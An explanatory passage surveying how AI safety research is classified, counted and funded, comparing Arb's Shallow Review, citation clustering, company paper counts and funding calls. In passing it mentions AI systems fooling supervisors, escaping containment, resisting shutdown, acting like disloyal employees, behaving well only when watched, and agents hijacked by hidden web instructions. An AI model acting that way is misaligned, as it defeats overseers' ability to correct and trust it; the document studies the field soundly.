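The largest change came in 2025, when Arb replaced the division between understanding and control with one between white-box and black-box methods. White-box researchers look inside a model, while black-box researchers mostly work with its behaviour. Arb said it changed the structure to keep up with shifts in the field, and that the new agendas depended more on the type of solution and less on the charisma of the people behind them.

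The old division also had a flaw, because it sorted research by purpose and much research has more than one. In activation engineering, for example, researchers change the numbers inside a running model to alter its answers, which can serve to test a theory of how the model works or to make it behave better. The 2023 edition therefore listed it under both understanding and control.

The new division hasn't solved this problem. The 2025 edition lists activation engineering as a white-box method, but it also lists "steering" as a black-box method and describes it as manipulating a model's internal representations. The number of papers under each heading therefore depends on where Arb filed this work.

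Arb moved evaluations for a simpler reason. They had been part of the section on understanding existing models, but by 2025 there were so many that Arb gave them their own heading. Both changes make it hard to follow trends, because the section on understanding models can disappear one year even though researchers are still studying the same questions.

Arb asked a language model to revise the categories to fit the papers, and also tried automatic clustering, which groups similar documents without predefined categories. Neither gave good results, so the team revised the categories by hand and expected to have to do so again.

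### What the review misses

The review leaves out policy, strategy, misuse and society's resilience. In Dewey's terms, it covers most of system design and almost none of strategy. The narrow scope makes the review manageable, but anyone who read it as a survey of all work on superintelligence would be badly misled.

Arb admitted that, even within technical research, it mostly captured "legible work on legible problems", meaning work that someone can already write a paper about. It tried to include early and unclear ideas but generally failed. It also used only public information, so it missed private research at companies and ideas that circulate in unpublished documents.

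Publication counts can misrepresent the relative size of research agendas. The 2025 edition lists 44 publications on sparse coding, a way of breaking a model's internal activity into recognisable concepts, and 10 on agent foundations. More people probably work on sparse coding, but the work is also easier to publish, because a researcher can apply the method to another model and report the results. Someone working on agent foundations might spend a year improving their understanding of a problem and have little to publish.

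Surveys also leave out individual researchers. When *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) appeared, one researcher pointed out that this second edition omitted his agenda, on how the brain produces social instincts, which the first had included. The reviewers put it back. Arb warned readers in 2025 not to treat the absence of a person or paper as strong evidence that the work was unimportant.

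### Invented titles

After the 2025 edition was published, a more embarrassing error came to light in its entry on AE Studio, a company that looks for neglected approaches to alignment. A commenter who knew the company's work reported that the titles of all three publications in the entry were invented, although the links led to real papers. The entry also listed a criticism called "The 'Alignment Bonus' is a Dangerous Mirage", which apparently did not exist. Its web address contained the word "example", as if a language model had filled in a template.

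The wrong titles did limited harm because the links led to the right papers. The invented criticism was worse, since it suggested that somebody had examined the approach and found it dangerous.

Arb had said that it gave language models only one simple task at a time and watched the results closely. When another reader asked how much of the review was AI-written, the team replied that it had written everything itself and had explained how it used language models. Neither the team nor its outside readers caught these entries, whatever produced them.

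One bad entry out of 70 doesn't show how common such errors are, but checking a random sample would give an estimate. If 100 randomly chosen links all had the right titles, we could be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of all the titles were wrong, which would still allow up to 24 errors among 800 links. For now, the review is a good way to find papers, but it isn't reliable enough to cite for a title or a criticism without opening the link.

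Leech warned from the start that the 2023 edition probably contained more than ten inaccurate claims, and he invited readers to point them out.

### How many agendas address each problem?

The review also has a second classification. For each agenda, Arb guessed which of 13 core alignment problems it would help with if it succeeded. The list comes from a 2023 post by the researcher David Dalrymple, known as davidad, and reflects what Arb calls the "orthodox" view of the field. *Orthodox Problems* (2025), a page on the review's website, gives the number of agendas for each:

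| Problem | Agendas |
|---|---|
| Goals learned in training may not carry over to new situations | 29 |
| A superintelligence can fool its human supervisors | 26 |
| Human values are fragile and hard to specify | 24 |
| A superintelligence can hack the software that supervises it | 13 |
| Very different goals all give an AI reason to protect itself and gather resources | 8 |
| An AI in a sealed environment might escape | 8 |
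| Corrigibility, or willingness to be corrected, does not come naturally to an agent with a goal | 6 |
| Decisive action to prevent a catastrophe should be fair to everyone | 4 |
| People cannot bargain as equals with a superintelligence | 3 |
| Humanlike minds are not necessarily safe | 3 |
| Somebody else may deploy an unsafe superintelligence first | 3 |
| Decisive action may itself require dangerous abilities | 1 |
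| Plans for decisive action may be too complex for people to check | 0 |

The numbers add up to 128 because an agenda can address several problems. The topics at the bottom of the table may not be neglected, for several reasons.

The zero for incomprehensible plans mostly reflects the review's scope. The 2024 edition says it omitted the problem because it was largely out of scope, and gives the same warning about other problems it scarcely covered. Preventing somebody else from deploying an unsafe system is mainly a job for governments and companies. The review leaves out policy, so its count of three would not include policy work on that problem, however much there was.

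Each agenda also counts once, whatever its size. Red-teaming, in which researchers attack models to see what goes wrong, had more than 100 full-time workers by Arb's estimate and 57 listed publications. Tests of whether AI agents can copy themselves to other computers had 10 to 20 workers and three publications. Both are among the eight agendas that address escape. The staff estimates are also rough. Leech put the number of people who train models to give better answers at about 1,000 in 2023, and Arb put it at over 500 in 2025, although the field had grown meanwhile.

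The number of agendas per problem also depends on how the list divides the problems. An AI that resists being switched off is both a failure of corrigibility and an example of an AI protecting itself. Six agendas address corrigibility and eight address self-protection, so between eight and 14 address at least one of them, depending on how many address both. A funder who looked only at the figure of six might think shutdown was more neglected than it is.

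Arb's guesses can also be wrong. After the 2024 edition was published, Alex Altair, who studies agent foundations, objected that his agenda had little to do with bargaining with a superintelligence and was not aimed at the worst case. The reviewers accepted his corrections. One such mistake changes a count of three by a third but has little effect on a count of 26.

Large differences are more informative. Many more technical agendas probably address the deception of supervisors than address corrigibility, because a few mistakes could not close a gap of 20. Deception may still be poorly covered, though. Arb asked what each agenda would help with if it succeeded, so 26 unpromising agendas would count the same as 26 excellent ones. The low number for corrigibility is a good reason to look for more work on the subject and ask why there is so little, but a funder would still need to find out whether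 anyone has a promising idea to pay for.

### Letting software find the categories

Before Arb's failed attempt at automatic clustering, Kirchner and colleagues (2022), in *Researching Alignment Research*, collected alignment papers and forum posts and used software to group them by their text. They got five clusters, which they labelled agent alignment, alignment foundations, tool alignment, AI governance and value alignment.

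Software sorted the documents into these groups, which look sensible, but Kirchner and colleagues still made the important decisions. They chose the number of groups, which they acknowledged was subjective, and the names. Five broad groups are also much easier for software to find than 70 agendas. It can tell an essay on decision theory from a paper on government policy by vocabulary, but two teams with rival plans for supervising AI may use nearly the same words.

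The data also showed a fall in preprints that did not reflect a real decline in research. An automatic survey can't detect gaps in its own data, so someone who knows the field has to spot them.

Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, used citations instead of wording. They worked at the policy research centre CSET, which had built a map of science by grouping papers that cite one another. They wanted to know where safety research appeared on it, and proceeded in four steps:

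1. They took three categories from earlier summaries of the field, namely robustness, interpretability and reward learning (having an AI learn what to aim for from people), and chose keywords for each.
2. They found 42 clusters in which at least 5% of the papers contained a keyword and at least half the papers were about AI.
3. They read 20 to 30 titles from each cluster and kept the 13 that seemed to be about safety.
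4. They checked a random sample from each of these and dropped any cluster in which fewer than 40% of the papers were relevant.

Eight clusters remained, with 15,197 papers. By Toner and Acharya's estimates of relevance, roughly 12,700 of these were about the three topics. Citations helped them find papers that used unfamiliar terms, because such papers still cite the same earlier work as other papers on the topic.

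Toner and Acharya found that attacks on image classifiers and similar models dominated research on robustness. A single cluster, almost entirely about such attacks, held 4,406 of the 6,154 papers. They suggested that the topic's prestige might have drawn people away from related problems. That may be right, but their search also favoured papers on attacks. They included the keywords "adversarial example" and "adversarial learning" but left out "distributional shift" because people use that term throughout machine learning. This made research on ordinary changes in a system's surroundings harder to find.

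Toner and Acharya also found a ninth cluster, which contained Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and the 2016 list of concrete problems by Amodei and colleagues. It didn't fit any of their three technical categories, so they described it in an appendix and left its 1,268 papers out of the total. They had good reason to, since they judged only about 41% of the papers relevant, and the most cited work was a popular book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil. But the count of over 15,000 safety papers therefore excludes the cluster that held the literature specifically about the control problem.

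Toner and Acharya were open about how much they had relied on judgement. This reliance shows in their estimates of one reward-learning cluster's relevance, which were 81% in the main text and 56% in the appendix. The cluster would have passed the 40% test either way. CSET updated its map before the study came out, and every cluster changed.

### Counting the companies' papers

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), Delaney, Guest and Williams of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, asked which research companies will do anyway, a narrower question that matters to funders. They gathered papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024, and put each of the 80 they included in whichever of 11 categories fit best.

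Better use of human feedback accounted for 39% of the papers, interpretability for 24%, robustness for 13% and safety evaluations for 11%. No other category had more than 4%. There were no papers on risks from several interacting AI systems, and none on controlling AI that might be misaligned.

Companies may keep some research secret, so Delaney and colleagues also considered whether each kind of work would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful. They concluded that three topics might progress slowly without outside money: interactions between AI systems, systems that are safe by design, and "model organisms", which are deliberately simple demonstrations of deception or other bad behaviour.

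Their forecast has had mixed results. Delaney and colleagues were right to leave AI control off that list even though they had found no papers about it, since both Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave it a prominent place in their research priorities in 2025. But Anthropic also published *Agentic Misalignment* that year, a prominent demonstration of bad behaviour in which models acted like disloyal employees. Companies evidently had more reason to study such behaviour than Delaney and colleagues expected.

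A coding error excluded some papers from the first version of the IAPS report, which IAPS's web page describes as covering 61 papers. Delaney and colleagues apologised and published a corrected version. Arthur Conmy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, then wrote in the comments on *IAPS*, Stein-Perlman's (2024) forum post about the report, that the data still missed about half of his company's interpretability output.

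Oscar Delaney replied that the missing papers had no keyword in the title and no link on the company's website. He declined to add them because correcting only one company's list would have been inconsistent. What counted as a paper also varied by company. The report included Anthropic's short research updates because Anthropic called them papers on its website, but left out similar blog posts from Google DeepMind.

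These corrections don't change the overall ranking. Conmy listed five more papers and two blog posts. If all seven counted, interpretability would rise from 24% to 30%, but human feedback would still lead at 36%. Comparisons between the companies are much less reliable, because they depend on how each company labels its work. Stein-Perlman's own objection was that counting papers doesn't measure their quality.

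### How big is the field?

Two larger efforts tried to measure safety research as a whole. CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) trained a model to recognise safety research in a large collection of academic articles. In *Still a drop in the bucket*, ETO reported about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, around 2% of all AI research. ETO used a very broad definition of safety and warned that the model sometimes included articles on other subjects. The count also left out articles published only in Chinese.

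*Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of how safety research treats racial harm, looked at papers accepted by major conferences. It counted 34 safety papers in 2020, or 0.5% of the total, and 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%.

Other people have used AI to build their own collections. For *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, a former trader new to the field started with about 350 papers and collected roughly 8,000 others that cited at least three of them. Anthropic's Claude models then read and labelled those that were clearly about safety. The database now has nearly 4,000 papers. This method finds obscure work with little effort, but its results depend on the starting papers and citations. It missed two papers from a well-known interpretability series because their preprint versions had almost no citations.

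| Survey | What it counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Delaney and colleagues | Papers from three companies, 2022 to mid-2024 | 80 |
| Shallow Review | Links to technical work, mostly from one year | About 800 |
| *Whose Safety?* | Safety papers at major conferences in 2025 | 1,282 |
| *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* | Papers found through citations | Nearly 4,000 |
| Toner and Acharya | Papers in eight clusters | 15,197 |
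| ETO | Academic articles, 2018 to 2023 | About 45,000 |

Some of this variation comes from the different periods the surveys cover, but most of it comes from their different definitions of safety research. ETO counts a paper on making an image classifier harder to fool, while Arb would count it only if it was relevant to the dangers of much more capable systems.

Estimates of growth vary just as much. Arb thought the field was growing by around 20% a year, while ETO's figures imply about 33% a year between 2018 and 2023. At the conferences in *Whose Safety?*, the number of safety papers more than tripled between 2023 and 2024 and then more than doubled. But the conferences were expanding, and researchers may also have begun to label existing work as safety once the subject became fashionable. The number of links in the Shallow Review is a particularly poor measure of growth, because Arb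 said it had also looked harder.

### Academic surveys and a taxonomy by one person

Academic literature surveys are more useful for learning how methods work. *AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) presents the subject as a cycle. Developers train a system using people's feedback and prepare it for unfamiliar conditions. They and others then check the result through evaluations, interpretability and governance, and what they find shapes the next round of training. The survey also names four aims for an aligned system: robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality.

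A student can see from the survey how the parts of alignment fit together, which is hard to learn from 800 links. But its cycle suits research on systems that people can repeatedly train and test. Agent foundations has no main heading, and governance gets about six pages, compared with 16 for learning from feedback. The survey also doesn't show which teams are hiring or which ideas people have abandoned.

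Surveys of superalignment have to work with evidence from weaker systems. The Shallow Review's website lists one called *The Road to Artificial SuperIntelligence*. *Towards Scalable Automated Alignment of LLMs* (2024) is closely related. It collects methods for aligning language models with little human labour and sorts them by the source of the training signal, such as another model's behaviour, another model's judgements or the results of acting in an environment. It also notes that research into how alignment training works has mostly used standard language tasks and general conversation, which provide little evidence about tasks that people can't check.

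In 2025, a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley posted a taxonomy of technical safety research that is much shorter than these surveys. It lists 31 topics in eight groups, with a line or two on each. The researcher called it a rough attempt, probably biased towards familiar areas, and asked readers for corrections.

Someone new to the field could read it in ten minutes, and it covers topics that the Shallow Review mostly leaves out, such as privacy, model theft and fairness. It doesn't list who works on what. Its categories also overlap, even though it has a single author. For example, an AI that learns the wrong goal and reveals it only in new situations appears under failures caused by strong optimisation, but distributional shift also covers failures to generalise to new situations.

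## Do the classifications agree with one another?

The classifications agree only in part, and they differ more over what to include than over how to group it. The comparison below covers five of the documents and six lines of research. It is this reference's own illustration, not a published result, and the six lines were chosen for variety, so they don't represent the whole field.

### Six lines of research in five documents

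In supervision by debate, two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a human judge, who may recognise the better case without being able to work out the answer alone. Verification of agreements between states means checking that countries keep their promises about AI, such as a promise not to train models above a certain size.

| Line of research | Dewey, 2015 | Soares and Fallenstein, 2014 | Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | Singapore Consensus, 2026 | Shallow Review, 2025 |
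|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument that most goals lead an agent to seek resources | Foresight | Nowhere | Side effects (?) | Risk assessment; development | Theory (?) |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | Foresight; system design | Nowhere | Nowhere | Risk assessment | Evals |
| Learning preferences from human feedback | System design | Value learning | Scalable oversight | Development | Black-box safety |
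| Supervision by debate between AIs | System design | Nowhere | Scalable oversight; reward hacking | Control | Make AI solve it |
| Monitoring of deployed agents | System design | Nowhere | Reward hacking; distributional shift | Control; societal resilience | Black-box safety; white-box safety |
| Verification of agreements between states | Strategy | Nowhere | Nowhere | Control; societal resilience | Nowhere |

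Where a cell lists two categories, the research fits both, and the better fit comes first. A question mark means the placement is doubtful. The Shallow Review column is less certain than the others because it is based on the names of the main headings.

Of the 30 placements, 13 are clear, seven fall into two categories, two are doubtful and eight are "nowhere". Only learning from human feedback has a place in all five documents.

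The argument about resources belongs in Dewey's foresight category because it is a claim about what superintelligent systems would be like. He also used it to define the control problem, in the passage that Conn excerpted. Soares and Fallenstein used it similarly. They state in their introduction that nearly all goals "can be better met with more resources", and in the rest of the agenda they treat this as a reason for the work rather than a topic to study.

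The closest match for power-seeking in the 2016 list is side effects. Amodei and colleagues warned that an agent might badly disrupt its surroundings for "even a tiny advantage" in its task, and Dewey described seizing resources as a side effect. But Amodei and colleagues discussed broken vases and damaged walls more than a general tendency to gain power, so the match is doubtful.

The Singapore Consensus covers power-seeking twice. Under risk assessment, it calls for research into how often and why AI systems use abilities such as seizing money or computing power. Under development, it lists power-seeking among the possible results of a system following its instructions too literally. In the Shallow Review, theory is the only obvious heading for arguments about power-seeking, although the review's second classification counts resource-seeking as a problem for other research to solve.

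Tests for dangerous abilities are the hardest to place in Dewey's scheme, because he sorted research by the question it is ultimately meant to answer, and one test can help answer two. A test counts as foresight when a team uses it to learn what later systems will be able to do, and as system design when a team uses it to learn whether its own model is safe to release.

The 2016 list by Amodei and colleagues covers accidents, so the tests have no place in it. It mentions deliberate misuse only among related topics, under the name "abuse". The Shallow Review has a large section for tests, but Arb left out misuse and tests of general ability. A test of whether a model can copy itself to another computer clearly belongs in that section, but a test of whether it can help someone make a weapon is a borderline case.

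Learning from human feedback is easy to place, but the 2016 list spreads it and closely related methods across several problems. Training a model to predict a person's judgements comes under scalable oversight, while methods in which a system learns from what people do appear as remedies for side effects, reward hacking and unsafe exploration. They overlap because Amodei and colleagues sorted by problem, and one remedy can help with several problems.

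Researchers proposed debate after both older documents, so where it fits in them depends on how they define their topics. Soares and Fallenstein's topic of Vingean reflection comes close, since the judge of a debate has to assess agents "more intelligent than the reasoner". But that topic is about an AI trusting its own successor, which debate doesn't address. In the 2016 list, debate fits scalable oversight, because the judge can't check everything. It also resembles a suggestion under reward hacking to build systems from parts that have different objectives and check one another.

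Soares and Fallenstein gave monitoring almost no attention. They wanted systems with no incentive to deceive their programmers, rather than systems that try to deceive them and fail. Further on, they added in one sentence that research on reliable containment could also prove fruitful. The 2016 list splits monitoring between tripwires, which catch an agent exploiting a planted weakness in its reward, and methods for detecting distributional shift.

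The Singapore Consensus classifies the monitoring of AI agents by who does it. A company that monitors its own agent is doing control research, while someone who looks for coordinated misuse across many companies' agents is working on societal resilience. The Shallow Review classifies monitoring by whether the monitor reads what the agent writes or the agent's internal activity. Arb deliberately lets the same work appear in several categories.

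Verification of agreements fits Dewey's "strategy" category, which covers how society can reduce the risk. The Singapore Consensus excluded policy research but included hardware that can prove who is running what, where and how much. It discussed this hardware mainly under control and again under societal resilience. Arb excluded both policy and what it called "technical policy".

### Putting a number on agreement

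The Rand index measures how far two classifications agree, even if their categories have different names. It compares how they treat each pair of items. With n items there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which makes 15 pairs for six items. If a is the number of pairs that both classifications put together, and b is the number that both keep apart, then

R = (a + b) / [n(n − 1)/2].

The index is 1 if the two classifications treat every pair alike and 0 if they treat every pair differently.

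Each item needs a single category, so the calculation uses the first one in each cell. Dewey's scheme then has three groups:

- the resource argument and tests
- human feedback, debate and monitoring
- verification.

The Singapore scheme also has three, since societal resilience is nobody's first choice:

- the resource argument and tests
- human feedback
- debate, monitoring and verification.

Both schemes put the resource argument with tests, and debate with monitoring, so a is 2. They disagree about four pairs, because only Dewey's scheme puts human feedback with debate and monitoring, and only the Singapore scheme puts verification with those two. Both keep the other nine pairs apart, so b is 9 and R is 11/15, or 0.73.

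If tests for dangerous abilities belong under Dewey's system design instead of foresight, his scheme separates them from the resource argument, while the Singapore scheme still groups the two together. Dewey's scheme also then groups tests with human feedback, debate and monitoring, which the Singapore scheme keeps separate from them. Four agreements become disagreements, and the index falls to 7/15, or 0.47. If tests stay under foresight and verification moves to societal resilience instead, the index rises to 13/15, or 0.87.

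| Placement | Together in both | Apart in both | Treated differently | Rand index | Average if shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choices from the table | 2 | 9 | 4 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Tests moved to system design | 1 | 6 | 8 | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| Verification moved to societal resilience | 2 | 11 | 2 | 0.87 | 0.67 |

The last column gives the average index expected if the six items were shuffled at random among groups of the same sizes. It is surprisingly high because any scheme with several categories puts most pairs in different categories. In the first calculation, nine of the 11 agreements are pairs that both schemes keep apart. This is weak evidence of a shared view, because two schemes can separate the same pair of items and still disagree about where a third belongs.

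The problem is clearer with finer categories. If we use the Singapore document's subsections instead of its four main areas, the only two items it groups together are monitoring and verification, which Dewey's scheme separates. The two classifications then have no grouped pair in common, but the index is still 10/15, or 0.67, because both separate the same 10 pairs.

Statisticians often correct for this with the adjusted Rand index, (R − E)/(1 − E), where E is the average from shuffling. The index is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. For the three rows of the table, it is 0.32, −0.18 and 0.59. Moving one item to another defensible category can therefore turn modest agreement into slightly less than chance would produce. Six items are too few for the index to settle whether the schemes agree, but it does show how much the answer depends on borderline cases.

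The index also doesn't count omissions, which are the largest differences in the comparison. Soares and Fallenstein's agenda has a place for only one of the six items, so it has no pairs to compare with another scheme.

### Why the placements differ

The classifications differ partly because they divide the field by different principles. This can change where debate belongs, even though nobody disputes what it is. Amodei and colleagues sorted problems by what goes wrong, so debate would go under people's inability to check a system's work often enough. Arb grouped agendas largely by type of solution, so debate would go with other ways of getting AI systems to do part of the safety work.

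The Singapore Consensus sorts research mainly by stage. It places debate in its control category, which its diagram describes as tools for use after a system has been deployed. But developers can also use debate to train a model, long before deployment, and by the paper's own principle that use belongs under development. Its writers probably kept all the research on supervising very capable systems in one place because readers would look for it there.

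Most of the gaps arise because the groups had different kinds of AI in mind. Soares and Fallenstein were thinking of a system that could find plans its programmers could not imagine. Tests and monitors seem much less useful against such a system, since it might behave well until it no longer had to. The Singapore writers were thinking mostly of general-purpose systems that companies already sell. They could point to cases in which monitoring had worked, such as Anthropic's detection in 2025 of an attempt to automate cyberattacks with its models.

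These judgements concern different systems, and they are compatible because monitoring can work on today's agents and fail on a superintelligence. A reader who compared only the category lists might wrongly think the two groups disagreed about the value of monitoring.

The intended reader also affected what each classification included. Dewey was writing for students who had not yet chosen between technical and political work, so he needed a category for each. Amodei and colleagues wanted machine-learning researchers to start experiments, and experiments on a cleaning robot would not help two governments trust each other. The Singapore writers hoped to inform governments' funding and coordination, so they had reason to include tools for checking whether countries keep their international promises.

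Even where both documents have a place for verification, they cover different parts of it, so counting it as a shared item makes the two schemes look more alike than they are. Dewey's strategy category could include research on which promises rival governments would accept and what would happen if one of them cheated. The Singapore document leaves those questions out of scope and covers how to build the hardware.

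### Words that change their meaning

Matching category names is even less reliable than matching research topics. "Robustness" has had at least three meanings. In their 2015 research priorities, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark called AI robust if its benefits are guaranteed and wrote that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do", which covers nearly all of AI safety. A year later, Amodei and colleagues used the word for coping with inputs unlike the training data, such as noisy recordings given to a speech system trained on clean ones. The 2026 Singapore Consensus uses it for coping with both unfamiliar inputs and inputs designed to make the system fail.

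Research on how hidden instructions on a web page can hijack an AI agent counts as robustness research in 2026. In 2016 it would have counted as security, which Amodei and colleagues listed separately from their five problems. The number of robustness papers would therefore be higher in 2026 even if researchers had done the same work in both years, because the term now covers more.

The meaning of "control" has narrowed instead. Dewey used "the control problem" for his whole subject, including strategy. Christiano called his 2015 blog *AI Control*, and Amodei and colleagues took much of their discussion of learning from occasional rewards from an essay there. Most researchers would now classify that essay as work on alignment or scalable oversight. The Singapore writers use "control" only for monitoring and intervening in a system that already exists.

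The "Verification" section of the 2026 Singapore Consensus is about checking whether an AI system meets its specification. The material on verifying agreements between countries is elsewhere, so a reader looking for it could turn to the wrong section.

The change in the meaning of "alignment" matters most. Soares and Fallenstein called a smarter-than-human system aligned if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. The Singapore writers observed that scientists still don't know what goals today's systems have, if any, and that in practice much research treats alignment as making AI behave as intended. A model that behaves perfectly only because it expects to be caught if it doesn't is not aligned under the 2014 definition, but it counts as aligned under the 2026 working definition until it misbehaves. Two researchers could therefore agree on every fact about the model and still disagree about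 whether it is aligned.

### Has anyone compared them systematically?

Nobody seems to have published a study that sorts one set of research projects under several of these classifications and measures how well they agree, though several people have done parts of this work.

Arb's methods page for the Shallow Review lists 18 other efforts to map the field, including the Singapore Consensus, but doesn't match their categories to the review's own. The Singapore Consensus merged earlier lists, which required deciding which topics were the same, but its writers did not publish a table showing the matches. When the postdoctoral researcher in Berkeley posted a taxonomy in 2025, a commenter who had worked on a similar one suggested checking how well the two matched.

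The closest published work is the AI Risk Repository, which Peter Slattery and colleagues released in 2024. It collects the risks named in 43 existing taxonomies and sorts them under common headings. The same approach could work for research agendas, although a research project is harder to place than a risk because it can address several problems at once.

Arb has also produced some of the data for comparing classifications. It labelled the agendas by general approach and by how optimistic their assumptions are, and guessed which alignment problems each would help with. Someone could use this data to test whether agendas under the same heading tend to address the same problems. That would only compare one team's classifications, though, and people who work together probably share assumptions.

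A better study would have several people independently sort a few hundred papers under each scheme. It would first need to measure how often two people using the same scheme disagree. If their placements differed about as often as one person's placements under two different schemes, the categories would be too vague for the comparison to mean much. The six examples here suggest this is a real possibility, since a single doubtful placement changed the index by more than a quarter of its full range.

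## Do agendas decide where the money goes?

Agendas have some influence on grants, mostly through open calls, in which a funder lists topics and researchers apply to work on them. But the largest recent grant for technical safety research began with a conversation, and the topics funders list depend partly on whom they know and what the newest models can do.

When a call does start from an agenda, the agenda's topics can become self-confirming. Applicants describe their work in the funder's terms, the funder pays for some of it, and the results go into the next survey of the field. A reader may then conclude that researchers independently chose these topics as the most important. Coefficient Giving issues calls and also helped pay for one such survey, the 2025 Shallow Review.

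### A call with 21 topics

Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* (2025), issued under its old name, Open Philanthropy, offered about $40 million over five months for technical safety research. It named 21 research areas in five clusters. The funder starred the areas it was most eager to support and put a dagger on those for which it would set a high bar.

| Cluster | Areas | Starred | High bar |
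|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial machine learning (attacking models to find their faults) | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Sophisticated misbehaviour in language models | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Model transparency | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Trust from first principles | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Alternative approaches | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The two areas in the last cluster are conceptual work on the risks from powerful AI and new "moonshots" for aligning superintelligence. They are probably the closest of the 21 to the superintelligence control problem as Dewey described it. Both have a dagger, even though one of the call's two stated motivations was to find safety techniques that would still work far beyond human level, and the funder was "far from confident" that any existing technique would. The funder may have set a high bar because proposals of this kind are hard to judge and it might reasonably expect many weak ones, not because it thought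 the areas unimportant. But the call advised anyone choosing between areas to avoid those with daggers, so it steered undecided researchers towards experiments on current language models.

Coefficient Giving acknowledged that its list of areas was biased towards subjects its evaluators knew, and did not present it as a ranking of the most important research. It expected to fund some work outside the list but gave priority to applications that fitted it.

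Applicants therefore had good reason to use the call's vocabulary. They first submitted a 300-word expression of interest, and the funder warned that it might ask them to connect their proposals to its motivations. Granted AI, a website that lists grants, reproduces a university's announcement that the computer scientist Huan Sun had won two grants under the call. The announcement describes the danger as AI systems "possibly pursuing goals no one gave them" and harming people, in nearly the same wording as the call.

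Shared wording doesn't show that Sun changed her research. A list of topics redirects research only if people take up projects they wouldn't otherwise have pursued, and an applicant can often describe an existing project in new terms. The funder did hope to redirect people, since it encouraged applications from researchers who had barely thought about the topics. Finding out whether it succeeded would require comparing what applicants, including rejected ones, worked on before and after the call.

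### Comparing topics with funded projects

The AI Safety Fund is a smaller programme, which makes it easier to compare its calls for proposals with the resulting grants. Its backers include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists the subjects of the fund's calls and 11 recipients, who shared more than $5 million. The sorting below is based on the projects' titles, so a few placements are uncertain.

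| Subject of the call | Projects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 3 | Detecting biological threats that mimic known proteins |
| Cybersecurity | 3 | Comparing people's performance in security work with and without AI |
| Evaluation of AI agents | 4 | Monitors that watch agents for scheming |
| Synthetic content | 0 | |
| Unclear | 1 | Measuring a "safety-adversary gap" in language models |

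Ten of the 11 projects fit the calls, so the subjects limited what the fund paid for. But no project title mentions synthetic content, such as realistic fake videos, which was one of the four subjects. Perhaps few of the more than 100 proposals concerned synthetic content, or reviewers thought the ones that did were weak. A count of the rejected proposals by subject would settle this, and other funders could then tell whether synthetic content needs more money or more researchers.

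The Future of Life Institute's 2015 programme had a much broader list. Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million to pass on to researchers, according to Open Philanthropy. The institute tied the programme to the research priorities that Russell, Dewey and Tegmark set out. One of the programme's projects, AI Impacts' study of abrupt technological progress, fits the forecasting pages of the longer companion survey. That match is weak evidence of influence, because the survey covered so much, from liability law to systems that rewrite themselves, that almost any relevant project would have fit.

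Musk's gift made a clearer difference than the list. *Superintelligence alignment as the world's top research priority*, a set of slides by Critch, gives estimates of worldwide spending that Sebastian Farquhar of the Global Priorities Project collected. Spending on technical research rose from $0.95 million in 2014 to $4.05 million in 2015 and $5.25 million in 2016. Adding related efforts brings the 2014 total to $2.62 million, so Musk's gift was nearly four times worldwide spending on the subject the year before. The programme probably accounts for part of the 2015 increase.

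The priorities document may also have helped to bring in another funder. Open Philanthropy had already paused its investigation of AI risk when it heard about the institute's 2015 conference. It attended, then read the open letter and the priorities document. It reasoned that if the signatories thought loss of control deserved research, their view was a reason to take the problem seriously. If they had signed without thinking about it, people well placed to study the danger were neglecting it, which was also a reason to prepare. Either way, the letter was a reason to fund research, so it may have prompted Open Philanthropy to act more than it changed its mind.

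*Announcing Safety Research Grants* (August 2026), from the AI company Thinking Machines, offered up to $50,000 per project in credits for Tinker, the company's service for fine-tuning (giving a trained model further training). It suggested topics under three headings: making models safer to release openly, understanding how alignment fails, and measuring risk. One proposed experiment would fine-tune a model on defensive computer security and measure how much its ability to attack also improved. Another would test whether safeguards survive deliberate attempts to train them away. The announcement opened the programme, so it lists no funded projects to compare with these topics.

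The list suits Thinking Machines, which had just released two models that anyone can download and alter. The company called the list "non-exhaustive on purpose" and invited other projects. But paying in credits narrows the range of research more than the list does, because a researcher studying treaties has no use for credits and a mathematician may have little.

The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project had £30 million, and OpenAI contributed $7.5 million. Members of the team that ran the project later helped found Resolution, the nonprofit that received the largest technical safety grant described below. The project may therefore have influenced later funding more through the people who ran it than through its research agenda.

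A funder can also make a category prominent by offering money for it. In *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), Astralis Foundation set aside around $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China could make AI safer, for example by acting as neutral inspectors of an agreement. Most technical agendas have no heading for this work. With that much money available, some researchers will probably start calling their work "middle powers" research, and a future survey may need a section for it.

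### How funders score a problem

Coefficient Giving looks for problems that are large, tractable and neglected for their size, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference on AI risk. People who use these criteria often write the value of an extra dollar as a product of three factors:

value per extra dollar = importance × tractability × neglectedness

- Importance is the value gained for each percentage point of the problem that gets solved.
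- Tractability is how many percentage points get solved for each 1% increase in resources.
- Neglectedness is the percentage by which an extra dollar increases resources.

If a problem already receives R dollars a year, one more dollar increases its resources by 100/R percent. Neglectedness is therefore easy to calculate once someone has decided what counts as the problem. The other two factors depend mostly on judgement.

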